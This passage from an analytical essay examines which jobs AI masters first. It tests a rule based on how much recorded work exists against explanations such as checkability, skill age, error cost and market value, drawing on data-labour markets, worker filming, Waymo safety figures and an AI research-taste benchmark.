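He is right that a simulation can't supply a fact that nobody has observed. How much that matters depends on how much of a job requires such facts. A restaurant owner can't learn from a simulator which dish will be popular in a town where nobody has sold it, but an AI might still learn from one how to cost a menu, run a kitchen and change the food order after a slow first week. An experienced Twilight Imperium player doesn't know what the others will do either, but probably copes better than Reed after adapting to so many opponents. Practice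 against a wide range of simulated opponents could teach an AI some of that skill.

Forethought replied to this kind of objection in September by distinguishing a trained network from the method used to train it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory. Forethought expects AI systems doing AI research to find a method that learns new work from about as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. They would develop it on some digital tasks, such as coding and maths, and then test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software and a few jobs in the real world.

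The examples don't all support this equally well. Chess and Go both have exact rules and unlimited replays, so a method that works for both may be no use for managing people. The Transformer did move to new kinds of data, but it needed huge numbers of images to learn about images, so it shows that a method can work in many fields but not that it can do so with little data. Human learning is the only example that works in many fields with little data, and Reed's argument applies to it too. Evolution had a very varied set of real problems to select on, and he doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a better learning method from a worse one without something similar.

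Forethought answers that evolution wasn't selecting for a method that would transfer, while an AI company could measure transfer and keep improving it. I find that fairly convincing for digital work, where there are plenty of different tasks to test on, but less so for jobs whose results take a year to appear.

Both sides think a model needs some real-world data to learn real-world tasks. Forethought also accepts that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data. So Reed establishes that some real information is necessary, but not that a model needs a lot of it. Forethought gives good reasons to think a better learning method would reduce the amount. But its argument that someone will find such a method soon depends on AI first taking over much of AI research.

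The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is closer to Reed's view. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that an AI has to keep learning from its own experience because the world is much more complicated than any simulator. The two have founded a company to build AI that learns this way, so they have a stake in the answer.

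A program called EfficientZero combines real experience with simulation. For every step it takes in a real Atari game, it plays dozens of simulated games. Patel says that after two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for the same two hours. The simulations let the program learn much more from those two hours, but it needs the real play to learn what to simulate. Patel hopes that future models will "dream" in this way about the work they do for each customer, though he admits that an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

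### Where missing recordings matter most

All this suggests a narrower scarcity rule, in which missing recordings should delay AI most on tasks where software can't check an attempt, or where a model can't make thousands of attempts because nobody can simulate the work. Whether software can check attempts might predict the order in which AI masters tasks better than recordings do, but the narrower rule doesn't depend on that.

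Under this version, a forecaster would distinguish between kinds of poorly recorded work. A newly invented board game has no recorded games, but AI could probably master it within days. Plumbing is easy to check, because a joint either leaks or it doesn't, but a robot has to practise on real pipes at real-world speed until someone builds a good enough simulator. Recordings of plumbers would save it a lot of time. The result of a salary negotiation is a number, so it is also easy to check, but it is hard to make a simulated employer behave like a real one.

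Recordings of similar work can also make up for the lack of an automatic test of success. We have no such test for whether an argument will change a particular stranger's mind, yet AI already persuades strangers better than professionals do, probably because it has read so many other arguments.

Running a department is the hardest of these cases, because results come slowly and nobody can rerun the same year with a different manager.

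## How quickly can missing recordings be made?

AI companies can pay people to make the recordings that practice can't replace, and they already spend heavily on this. A ranking of jobs by the recordings that exist today may therefore go out of date quickly. How quickly depends on what new recordings cost and whose permission they need.

### Paying experts for worked examples

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes how the expert-data industry works. An AI company hires lawyers, doctors or accountants through a contractor, usually for at least three months. The experts invent tasks from their field, write full solutions with explanations, and write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. The solutions can serve as demonstrations for fine-tuning. The rubric stands in for a verifier, because another model can use it to grade as many attempts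 as the company wants.

OpenAI's Project Mercury is the best-described example. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were earning $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. Each banker submitted one model a week, which had to follow banking conventions down to the margins and the italics on percentages. The banker then fixed any problems a reviewer found before the model went into OpenAI's systems. At that pace, 100 people would produce about 5,000 models a year. If each model took ten hours, they would cost less than $8 million in total, which is very little for a company then valued at $500 billion.

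These may not fully count as recorded demonstrations. El Chmouri mentions finished workbooks and corrections but no recordings of the bankers' screens, though the corrections preserve some of the bankers' mistakes.

Pay varies a lot. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour in October, physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. But the median advertised rate was $50 among the 4,968 openings listed on 5 December on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. The site's *AI Training Rate Card* shows one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance while another offered $24.

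The largest contracting companies have grown quickly. Mercor, which began as a recruiting tool in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor passed on roughly two-thirds to its contractors. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge AI, an older rival, at close to $1 billion a year.

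In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive said in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network has more than five million experts. Most of them can't have done much paid work, because two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or roughly $80 per expert for six months.

### Building places to practise

The same companies also sell practice environments, usually copies of software such as a spreadsheet program or a travel site, with tasks and a grader included. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, drew on interviews with 18 people who build or buy them. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of Slack around $300,000. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of the website copies, which would come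 to several million dollars at about $20,000 each.

More complicated software takes longer. Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor bought this year, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Foody.

Spending money doesn't guarantee a good environment. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies on sale are buggy and useless. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost. The interviewees said that finding experts is easier than checking their work. Some contractors may be using a chatbot to do the work.

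Buyers want tasks the model already gets right at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. For work the model can't do at all, they still need demonstrations or easier tasks first.

Even in programming, the best-recorded job, developers have to filter records heavily to turn them into practice tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 pull requests from GitHub and kept those with a clear description of the problem and tests that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. A count of raw recordings can thus overstate how much training material a developer has, though developers can also make more tasks by planting bugs in working code.

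### Filming people at work

Recording physical work requires cameras, and companies have started handing them out in large numbers. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese seamstress whose factory offered workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour to wear a head-mounted camera while they sewed. Almost everyone accepted. Such footage sells for 100 to 300 yuan (about $15 to $44) an hour.

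Freelance camera work can pay less than the hourly rate suggests. Mifeng, a Chinese data company, pays only for usable recordings, starting at 20 yuan an hour, and charges 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. Someone who records four usable hours in a day at the basic rate earns 80 yuan and could spend almost half of that on rent.

In April the retailer JD.com announced that it would collect 10 million hours of video within two years from up to 600,000 people, or only about 17 hours each. The American robot maker Figure pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying, and by October they had uploaded 37.5 million clips. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that pays gig workers to film jobs such as preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours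 in the platform's first month, nearly 50 times what NVIDIA used for its shirt-folding robot. It wants more than 10 million by March 2027.

Shao also reports that customers increasingly ask for footage of more tasks in more kinds of workplaces, filmed with wrist cameras as well as head cameras. This fits the robot experiments, in which varied footage helped more than extra hours of the same thing.

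The factory workers in Karur seem to have had less choice than the seamstress. Shoba Kirubakaran, the apron packer NPR interviewed, was wearing a camera for the third time. She has worked at the factory for ten years and earns $90 a month for working six days a week, less than 40 cents an hour. Some Indian workers are paid by the hour for filming, but NPR found that many others appear to have to do it without any explanation. Astha Kapoor, who studies the effects of technology at the Aapti Institute, called this "exploitation of labor".

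Objectways, which gathers the film in Karur and sells it to AI developers, also films staged tasks. Young men wearing head cameras use grippers shaped like a robot's claws to screw bottle lids on and off about 100 times, and a woman chops onions in a mock kitchen. The company also pays Americans to film their own housework, because a robot trained only on film of Indian stainless steel plates might grip a ceramic one hard enough to break it.

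### Recording screens

Office work should be easier to record, since software can log every click. Meta tried this with its own staff, announcing in April that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would record employees' keystrokes and mouse movements because its models were still poor at using things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The company said the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

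Employees couldn't opt out at first. They worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap it. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, which didn't satisfy the protesters. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. It was still on hold two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta says taking part will be optional if the programme returns. It hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data.

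Meta's engineers are well paid and hard to replace, and they stopped the recording. Kirubakaran told NPR that packing is the only job she knows. If that contrast holds more widely, companies may record poorly paid manual work sooner than well-paid office work, even though office work is technically easier to record.

### What would it cost to record every job?

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The arithmetic is right. At 40 hours a week, they would record about 690,000 hours in that time, or about 333 years of full-time work at 2,080 hours a year.

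Doing this for all 923 occupations in O*NET would take 923,000 people and produce about 640 million hours, an average of 34,000 hours per O*NET task statement. That average is more than all the film NVIDIA used. At an assumed $20 an hour, it would cost about $13 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research in 2026, so one leading company could almost afford it alone.

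The total depends heavily on the hourly cost:

| Assumed cost of one recorded hour | Where the figure comes from | Total for 923 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Bonus for the seamstress (易) | $1 billion |
| $20 | Assumption | $13 billion |
| $50 | Median advertised pay (AITraining.jobs) | $32 billion |
| $88 to $118 | Filming and preparing robot data | $57 billion to $76 billion |
| $150 | Project Mercury (El Chmouri) | $96 billion |

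The low figure applies when people film work they would be doing anyway, and the high one when an expert does extra work for the camera. The fourth row adds the cost of making the footage usable. An unnamed industry expert put this processing at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for filming, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, and screen recordings may need less preparation, but the actual cost is probably several times $13 billion. That would still be small compared with American wages, which total more than $10 trillion a year.

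Speed is a bigger problem than money. Recording 640 million hours in four months means recording 160 million a month, about 160 times what Memories.ai says it collected in its first month. In its estimate, Forethought assumes that the whole world cooperates and expects AI by then to learn from about as little experience as a person does. With today's methods, 333 years of recorded bookkeeping might not be enough for a model to master the job.

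### What the sum leaves out

Rare events would hardly appear. Something that happens to a worker once in a 30-year career would appear about 11 times in 333 years of film, and something that happens once in a thousand careers would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Companies could stage some of these events, as airlines do when they train pilots in simulators, but only the ones they already know about.

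Some skills are very rare. If only 20 people can restore a certain kind of pipe organ, filming all of them for four months records less than seven years of experience. O*NET's broad categories hide much of this scarcity. It counts lawyers as one occupation, but spreading a thousand lawyers evenly over 50 specialities would leave only 20 in each.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally good. A thousand ordinary plumbers would record ordinary plumbing, including shortcuts and bad habits, whereas a developer who wants an AI to master the trade needs film of the best plumbers or some way to tell good work from bad. Judging a pipe joint is easy enough, but the results of a teacher's, psychiatrist's or investor's work may show only years later. Four months of film would contain their decisions but not how those decisions turned out.

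Archives could fill part of that gap. Hospital records show what happened to patients treated ten years ago, and bank records show which loans went bad. But these records mostly leave out the steps that led to each decision, and the hospital or bank would have to agree to share them.

### Who has to agree?

A plumber can decide to wear a camera, although the customer may object to having their kitchen filmed. Recording other kinds of work requires permission from people who gain nothing from the recording.

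In the United States, a hospital must generally get a patient's written permission or remove identifying details before giving records to a company that wants to train a product on them. Software can take the names out of a transcript, but faces and voiceprints also count as identifying details, so a film of a consultation is much harder to anonymise. Companies can evidently still get some records, since Google licensed almost 99,000 transcripts of clinic visits to train AMIE. The law mostly makes text easier to obtain than video, which favours training on the parts of a doctor's work that text captures well.

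Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so they usually need a client's consent before sharing anything about a case. AI companies avoid this problem by paying lawyers to work on invented cases, which is how a civil rights lawyer can earn $400 an hour with "no client involved", according to PYMNTS. A model can learn the lawyer's reasoning from these cases, but not much about frightened clients who leave out the most important fact.

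Salary negotiations are hard to record for the same reason. California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. An employee might be willing to sell a recording of their pay talks, but the employer has good reason to refuse consent.

Trade secrets protect knowledge specific to a company. Foody distinguishes between how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, rules and standards. Freelance experts can supply the general knowledge, but only the company can supply the rest, which may give it an advantage over its competitors.

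### Would companies sell their data?

Forethought takes this last obstacle most seriously. A firm that gives its records to an AI company risks seeing the resulting AI sold to its rivals. But Forethought gives two reasons to think that most firms will eventually agree to share their records.

An AI company could pay a firm more than the firm ever expected to earn in profit, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because AI trained on the firm's records could be useful across the whole economy. Forethought finds this argument only partly convincing, because a chief executive may prefer running the business to selling it, or may hold out for more.

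Forethought puts more weight on exclusive deals. The AI company would train a version of its model on a firm's records and promise that only that firm could use it. The firm would keep its advantage, which would now come from an AI as well as its staff. Forethought argues that once one firm in a competitive industry has done this, the others will find it hard to avoid doing the same.

Forethought itself lists reasons such deals might fail: firms may not trust the AI company, employees may resist, the law may get in the way, and firms are often slow to change. Firms already have some reason to distrust the data industry. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March and hadn't resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Recordings of Meta's own staff also leaked inside the company. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several other AI companies stopped buying from Scale so that Meta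 couldn't see what data they wanted, according to Kourabi and Patel. A hospital could reasonably be just as careful about its own data.

Exclusive deals also mean less data for each model. In four months, a firm with 30 people in a role can record ten years of experience, not 333, and the AI company can't combine it with records from other firms. Ten years might be plenty for an AI that learns like a person, but today's models would struggle with so little data. Barber and Denain also found that sellers of practice environments charge four to five times as much for an exclusive deal, because they give up the chance to sell the same environment again.

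The argument from competition works better for some kinds of work than for others. Courts have no rivals, and many schools and hospitals face little pressure from theirs. Even in competitive industries, the first firm would have to use only its own records to build an AI good enough to worry its competitors.

But to record 1,000 bookkeepers, AI companies need only a few willing employers among the many thousands that have bookkeepers. Refusal matters much more when only a few firms have the skill, as in making the most advanced computer chips. So Forethought is probably right about common jobs and too optimistic about rare ones.

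### Companies record the most valuable work first

AI companies buy the most valuable recordings first. Coding environments are in the highest demand. Kourabi and Patel think some failed start-ups found buyers because their private code could become training material. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies focus very heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected office software to be the next big area.

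Tests of AI show a similar pattern. The public benchmarks selected for Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* cover 29 of 36 computing occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Benchmarks show where developers are looking, though not what data they buy. Many healthcare practitioners earn more than most office workers, so pay can't be the only reason for the gap. Much of their work is hands-on, and their records are confidential.

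The number of workers in an occupation matters as well as their pay. At $20 an hour, 690,000 hours of recordings cost about $14 million, whatever the job. Suppose one occupation has a million workers who earn $100,000 each, and another has 2,000 who earn $40,000 each. Employers pay the first group $100 billion a year, so the recordings would pay for themselves if AI saved about 0.014% of that. They pay the second group $80 million a year, and the recordings would cost about a sixth of that. The second job may go unrecorded for years, even if it would be easy to film.

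Labour shortages create demand for robots, as high wages do. Objectways' Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting remote solar panels and pulling the stems off chillies. These jobs are poorly paid, but companies may record them before better-paid work that has no shortage of applicants.

This makes a simple test of the scarcity rule hard to interpret. If programming turns out to be the best-recorded job and among the first that AI masters, the recordings may be the cause. But companies also had the most to gain from automating programming, so they bought more recordings, built more practice environments and spent more computing power on it. A shortage of recordings for a job would then be partly a sign that companies had put little effort into automating it. To separate the effect of recordings from the effect of effort, a forecaster would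 want to know how many recordings of each job exist, what more would cost and who would pay for them.

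## Do other explanations predict the order better?

AI companies buy the most recordings of the work they most want to automate, so programming's early place in the order could be due to either the recordings or the money. Several other explanations also predict that place, since programming is a new skill in evolutionary terms, software can check much of it, and it employs many well-paid people. Driving, prose and scientific research are better tests because the explanations make different predictions about them.

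### How old the skill is

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He thought evolution was the reason, since animals have been improving at sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, algebra feels harder to people than seeing because they are much worse at it.

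Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, turned this into a forecast. Like Patel, he thinks the human genome is too small for evolution to have written specific skills into the brain, so evolution could only improve the brain's layout, way of learning and basic instincts. He expects these improvements to be greatest for skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and grasping, so AI should master those last.

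Nobody can measure how much evolution optimized people for accounting, so Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training as a proxy. Natural selection tends to even out abilities that matter a lot. He says nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. By this measure, AI should master skills with wider gaps earlier.

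On this basis he expected early automation of the abstract parts of maths and research, software engineering, novels, music, digital art and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected automation to take longer for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

Most of this looks right two years later, though AI was already strong at code and competition maths in December 2024, so those were easy to predict. The proxy is less reliable. One reader replied that Olympic gymnasts are far better than almost anyone else could become with any amount of training, so the proxy would put gymnastics among the skills AI masters early. Erdil calls his picture speculative and says the proxy doesn't always work well.

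His theory also partly overlaps with the scarcity rule, since he expects AI to do best where it can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He thought the data shortage would be especially severe in management, and expected AI to make managers more productive without taking their jobs.

A more basic objection is that nobody has ever tested the paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that AI researchers only discuss two kinds of task. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, like playing football, make good research problems because a solution clearly exists. Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, like searching the web, are useful. Researchers don't discuss tasks that are easy for both, like measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, like predicting hit songs.

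This kind of selection can create a paradox even when difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. If we drop the 50 that nobody discusses, which are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

The essay's best counterexample is computer vision, which people used to cite as proof of the paradox. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips became dramatically better at recognising objects, although eyes were as old as ever. (The scarcity rule can claim some credit here, because researchers had released ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, in 2009.)

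The scarcity rule has the same weakness as the paradox. People tend to illustrate it with coding and plumbing, which fit the rule, but nobody has tested it on a random sample of tasks.

### How easily someone can check the result

The AI researcher Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on. A checker can judge many attempts at once, each within seconds and with few mistakes, and can score how good an attempt is as well as whether it passed. Sudoku is an ideal example. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet might take years to test.

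Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls whether a task can be checked the "most predictive feature" of what AI will learn, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He adds that the learner must be able to start over and make many attempts efficiently, which is roughly what Patel means by a grindable task.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks anyone has proposed. But he also says that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check. His sample therefore has the Moravec problem too, since it leaves out the hard-to-check tasks. Persuasion is a counterexample, because AI got good at it early even though the only way to check an attempt is to ask a person whether their mind has changed.

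The feasibility scores from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink are the closest thing to a ranking of occupations by checkability. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest. Musicians and chief executives score much lower than they do on ordinary exposure indices, while power plant operators and railway conductors score higher. These scores conflict with Erdil's theory on music and management, which he expected AI to master early. The comparison isn't quite fair to him, since he was writing about composing, and playing an instrument needs a body.

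### How long the work takes

Long tasks could be hard for AI because they have more steps to get wrong. If a ten-hour task were just ten one-hour tasks in a row, a model that succeeded at 60% of the short ones would succeed at 0.6% of the long ones.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a weaker effect of task length. They had 41 language models attempt about 12,000 examples of written tasks drawn from O*NET, and collected more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. An attempt succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. From the average success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the rate by only 6.6 points. In about half of the job families, length made no detectable difference.

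These tasks came with the necessary information, so the result may not hold for a ten-hour job that starts with finding out what the client wants. Still, it suggests that task length is a weak predictor, as does the Remote Labor Index, where longer freelance projects didn't fail more often.

The differences between job families are awkward for the scarcity rule. Success was lowest in law, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. Lawyers publish far more writing than repair workers do. (The repair tasks were only the written part of the job, and lawyers may be stricter graders.)

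A task's length is also different from the delay before its result is known. Interviewing a job candidate may take an hour, but the employer won't know for a year whether hiring them was a good decision. Delay ought to matter more than length, because a learner who waits a year for each result gets few chances to improve. But nobody seems to have measured delay across many jobs.

### What a rare mistake costs

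Driving is the hardest case for the scarcity rule. Millions of people drive every day, and a car can record what its cameras see along with every movement of the wheel and pedals. That recording is far more complete than a film of a plumber. Yet AI wrote good code before it drove taxis at scale.

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that he had ridden in an early car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, in about 2014. The drive around Palo Alto was perfect, and he thought the product was close to ready. The product took roughly another decade because a taxi service has to fail far less often than a demonstration does. He calls the work a "march of nines" because going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. Tesla managed two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, four more would take seven to ten years.

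Rare mistakes are also slow to measure. According to Waymo, human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one in nearly 5 million miles. To be 95% sure that its cars do better, a company would have to drive them about 14 million miles without such a crash, because e^(−0.21 × 14.3) is about 0.05. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, almost three years, while a programmer can run a test suite in minutes.

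Driving could still fit the scarcity rule if recordings contain too few dangerous moments, which are rare. But the rule would then depend on how many rare events a job contains and how much they matter, and a forecaster couldn't learn that by counting hours of recordings.

Moravec's paradox also predicts that AI would master driving late, because driving depends on sight. The 2014 drive counts against this, since the car could evidently see well enough for an ordinary trip. But Patel objected that much of the following decade was spent on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding someone who waves a car down the road. He suggested that today's general models already have much of this ability, so the next job where mistakes are serious might not take a decade. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of it they have without extra work.

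By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that American regulators require and adjusts the human figure for the streets its cars use most. Judged by safety, AI seems to have mastered city driving in the places Waymo serves.

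In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that Waymo's remote staff in California still assisted its cars about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter, or roughly once every 200 miles. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides there in September, but its cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger.

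Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next, according to the Fortune article *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The losses could slow adoption, but they are weak evidence about whether the cars can drive.

### Research judgement

Choosing the next experiment is a standard example of tacit skill. Published papers describe the experiments that worked and mostly leave out the ideas researchers dropped. The scarcity rule would therefore predict that AI masters this skill late, but Erdil placed it early in the order.

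Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it in *TasteVal* with eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each attempt, the model under test decided what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, using up to 40 hours on a single chip.

The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, without using AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

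Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. The model cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4 had reached about 0.03 times the human baseline.

The scarcity rule clearly fails to predict this, unless AI companies have trained their models on logs of their own experiments, which outsiders can't check. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. For four of the problems, they also made a version that hid the score and didn't say how it was calculated. On those versions, Claude Opus 5.0's performance fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the baseline, and that of the much weaker Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

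With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts could see their scores. The comparison is still valuable because its conditions differ only in whether the model can check its work. It can't show how a model would perform if it had never had a score to learn from in training.

Some of the skill was missing too. The strongest experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI grader found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in any of the experts'. Neither the models nor the experts had to choose which problem was worth working on, which may be the most tacit part of research.

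### Prose and the price of work

Prose, by contrast, is abundant on the internet, and because the text itself is the work, a model can learn from finished articles without seeing the drafts. The scarcity rule therefore predicts that AI would master writing among the first jobs, along with coding.

In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over three pieces of real work to AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results:

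| Task | What happened | Researcher's forecast for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Claude Code made a working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote something readable, but the researcher would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT's browser copied the main text to one site and made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

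The researcher expected AI to master the article last, even though they found it much easier than the website. Claude's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the questions it was supposed to cover. After two rounds of feedback totaling about forty comments, the draft had graphs and links but was still stilted and inaccurate.

One person's judgement of three tasks isn't much evidence, and the models are now far better. The researcher also thought data analysis, graphs and missing context limited Claude more than its prose did. But when Epoch tested six newer models on its staff's work in November, none met its standard for employees, so the pessimism still seems reasonable.

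The researcher gives two reasons to expect writing to lag behind code. First, companies can't easily measure progress in writing, because it is hard to judge whether one article is better than another. Second, writing is worth less. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software, about nine times the $25 billion for writing.

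Market value doesn't explain much of the order, though it is a sensible explanation of where companies spend money. Driving is worth a lot of money, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February alone, yet driving came late. Maths was one of the first subjects AI got good at, although there are few mathematicians. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear link between an occupation's salary and its feasibility score once they accounted for seniority, so pay and checkability don't seem to go together.

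### Scoring the explanations

The table below gives each explanation's prediction for nine kinds of work. An asterisk marks a cell based on judgement; the others follow from the sources and tests described above. "Late" under checkability means the work is hard to check or hard to practise.

| Work | Recordings | Age of skill | Checkability | Length or delay | Cost of errors | Market value | What has happened |
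|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | early | early | early | early* | middle | early | Early |
| Mathematics | early* | early | early | early* | early* | late* | Early |
| Designing AI experiments | late* | early | early | middle* | early* | early* | Early, on problems with a score |
| Persuading strangers by text | late* | early | late* | early* | early* | middle* | Early |
| Driving | early* | late* | middle* | early* | late | early* | Later, in some cities |
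| Prose | early* | early | late | middle* | early* | middle | Not yet* |
| Plumbing | late | late | late* | early* | middle* | middle* | Not yet |
| Surgery | late | late | late* | late* | late* | middle* | Not yet |
| Management | late* | early | late | late* | late* | early* | Untested |

Counting pairs gives each explanation a rough score, as with Kendall's tau. Leaving out management, AI mastered four kinds of work early and one later, and it hasn't yet mastered three. That makes 4 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 19 pairs in which one kind clearly came before the other. If an explanation doesn't predict an order for a pair, that pair is a tie.

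| Explanation | Right | Wrong | Tied | (Right − wrong) ÷ 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Age of skill | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Cost of errors | 11 | 3 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Length or delay | 9 | 2 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Market value | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Recordings | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0.11 |

The scarcity rule comes last, but these scores could easily change. Eight kinds of work is a small, non-random sample, and more than half of the predictions are guesses made after the results were known. If persuasion counts as well recorded because novels and forums are full of arguments, driving as poorly recorded because accidents are rare, and prose as poorly recorded because drafts seldom survive, the scarcity rule gets 12 pairs right and none wrong.

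All three changes are defensible, so a forecaster can make the rule do well by deciding afterwards what counts as a recording. Checkability has this problem to some extent. Its score drops from 0.74 to 0.42 if plumbing counts as early because anyone can see a leak.

### Telling the causes apart

Software work is recorded, checkable, digital and valuable, so AI's early success at it supports nearly every explanation equally. Surgery lacks most of these traits, so AI's slow progress there doesn't separate the explanations either. More examples like these would raise every explanation's score without showing which cause matters.

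The feasibility scores show how tangled the properties are. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rated tasks on eight of them, including how easily software could check the result, simulate the setting and give frequent feedback. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight ratings. Tasks that are good for training in one way are usually good in most of the others. (Some of this may come from a model giving all eight ratings at once, since a rater who likes a task may mark it up on everything.)

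The useful comparisons change one thing at a time. Hiding the score in TasteVal changed only checkability, and the models did about half as well. Adding film of human hands to robots' training changed only the recordings, and most of the robots improved. So checkability and recordings both matter, but neither experiment shows which matters more across the whole economy.

Comparisons between similar jobs favour checkability as an explanation. Proofreading and writing both consist of text, but it's much easier to tell whether a proofreader caught an error than whether an essay is good. Proofreaders rank second of all 894 occupations on the feasibility index, and proofreading is among the editors' tasks for which people measurably use Claude. Code and prose are both plentiful online, and code came first, though code is also worth more than prose, which could help explain the order.

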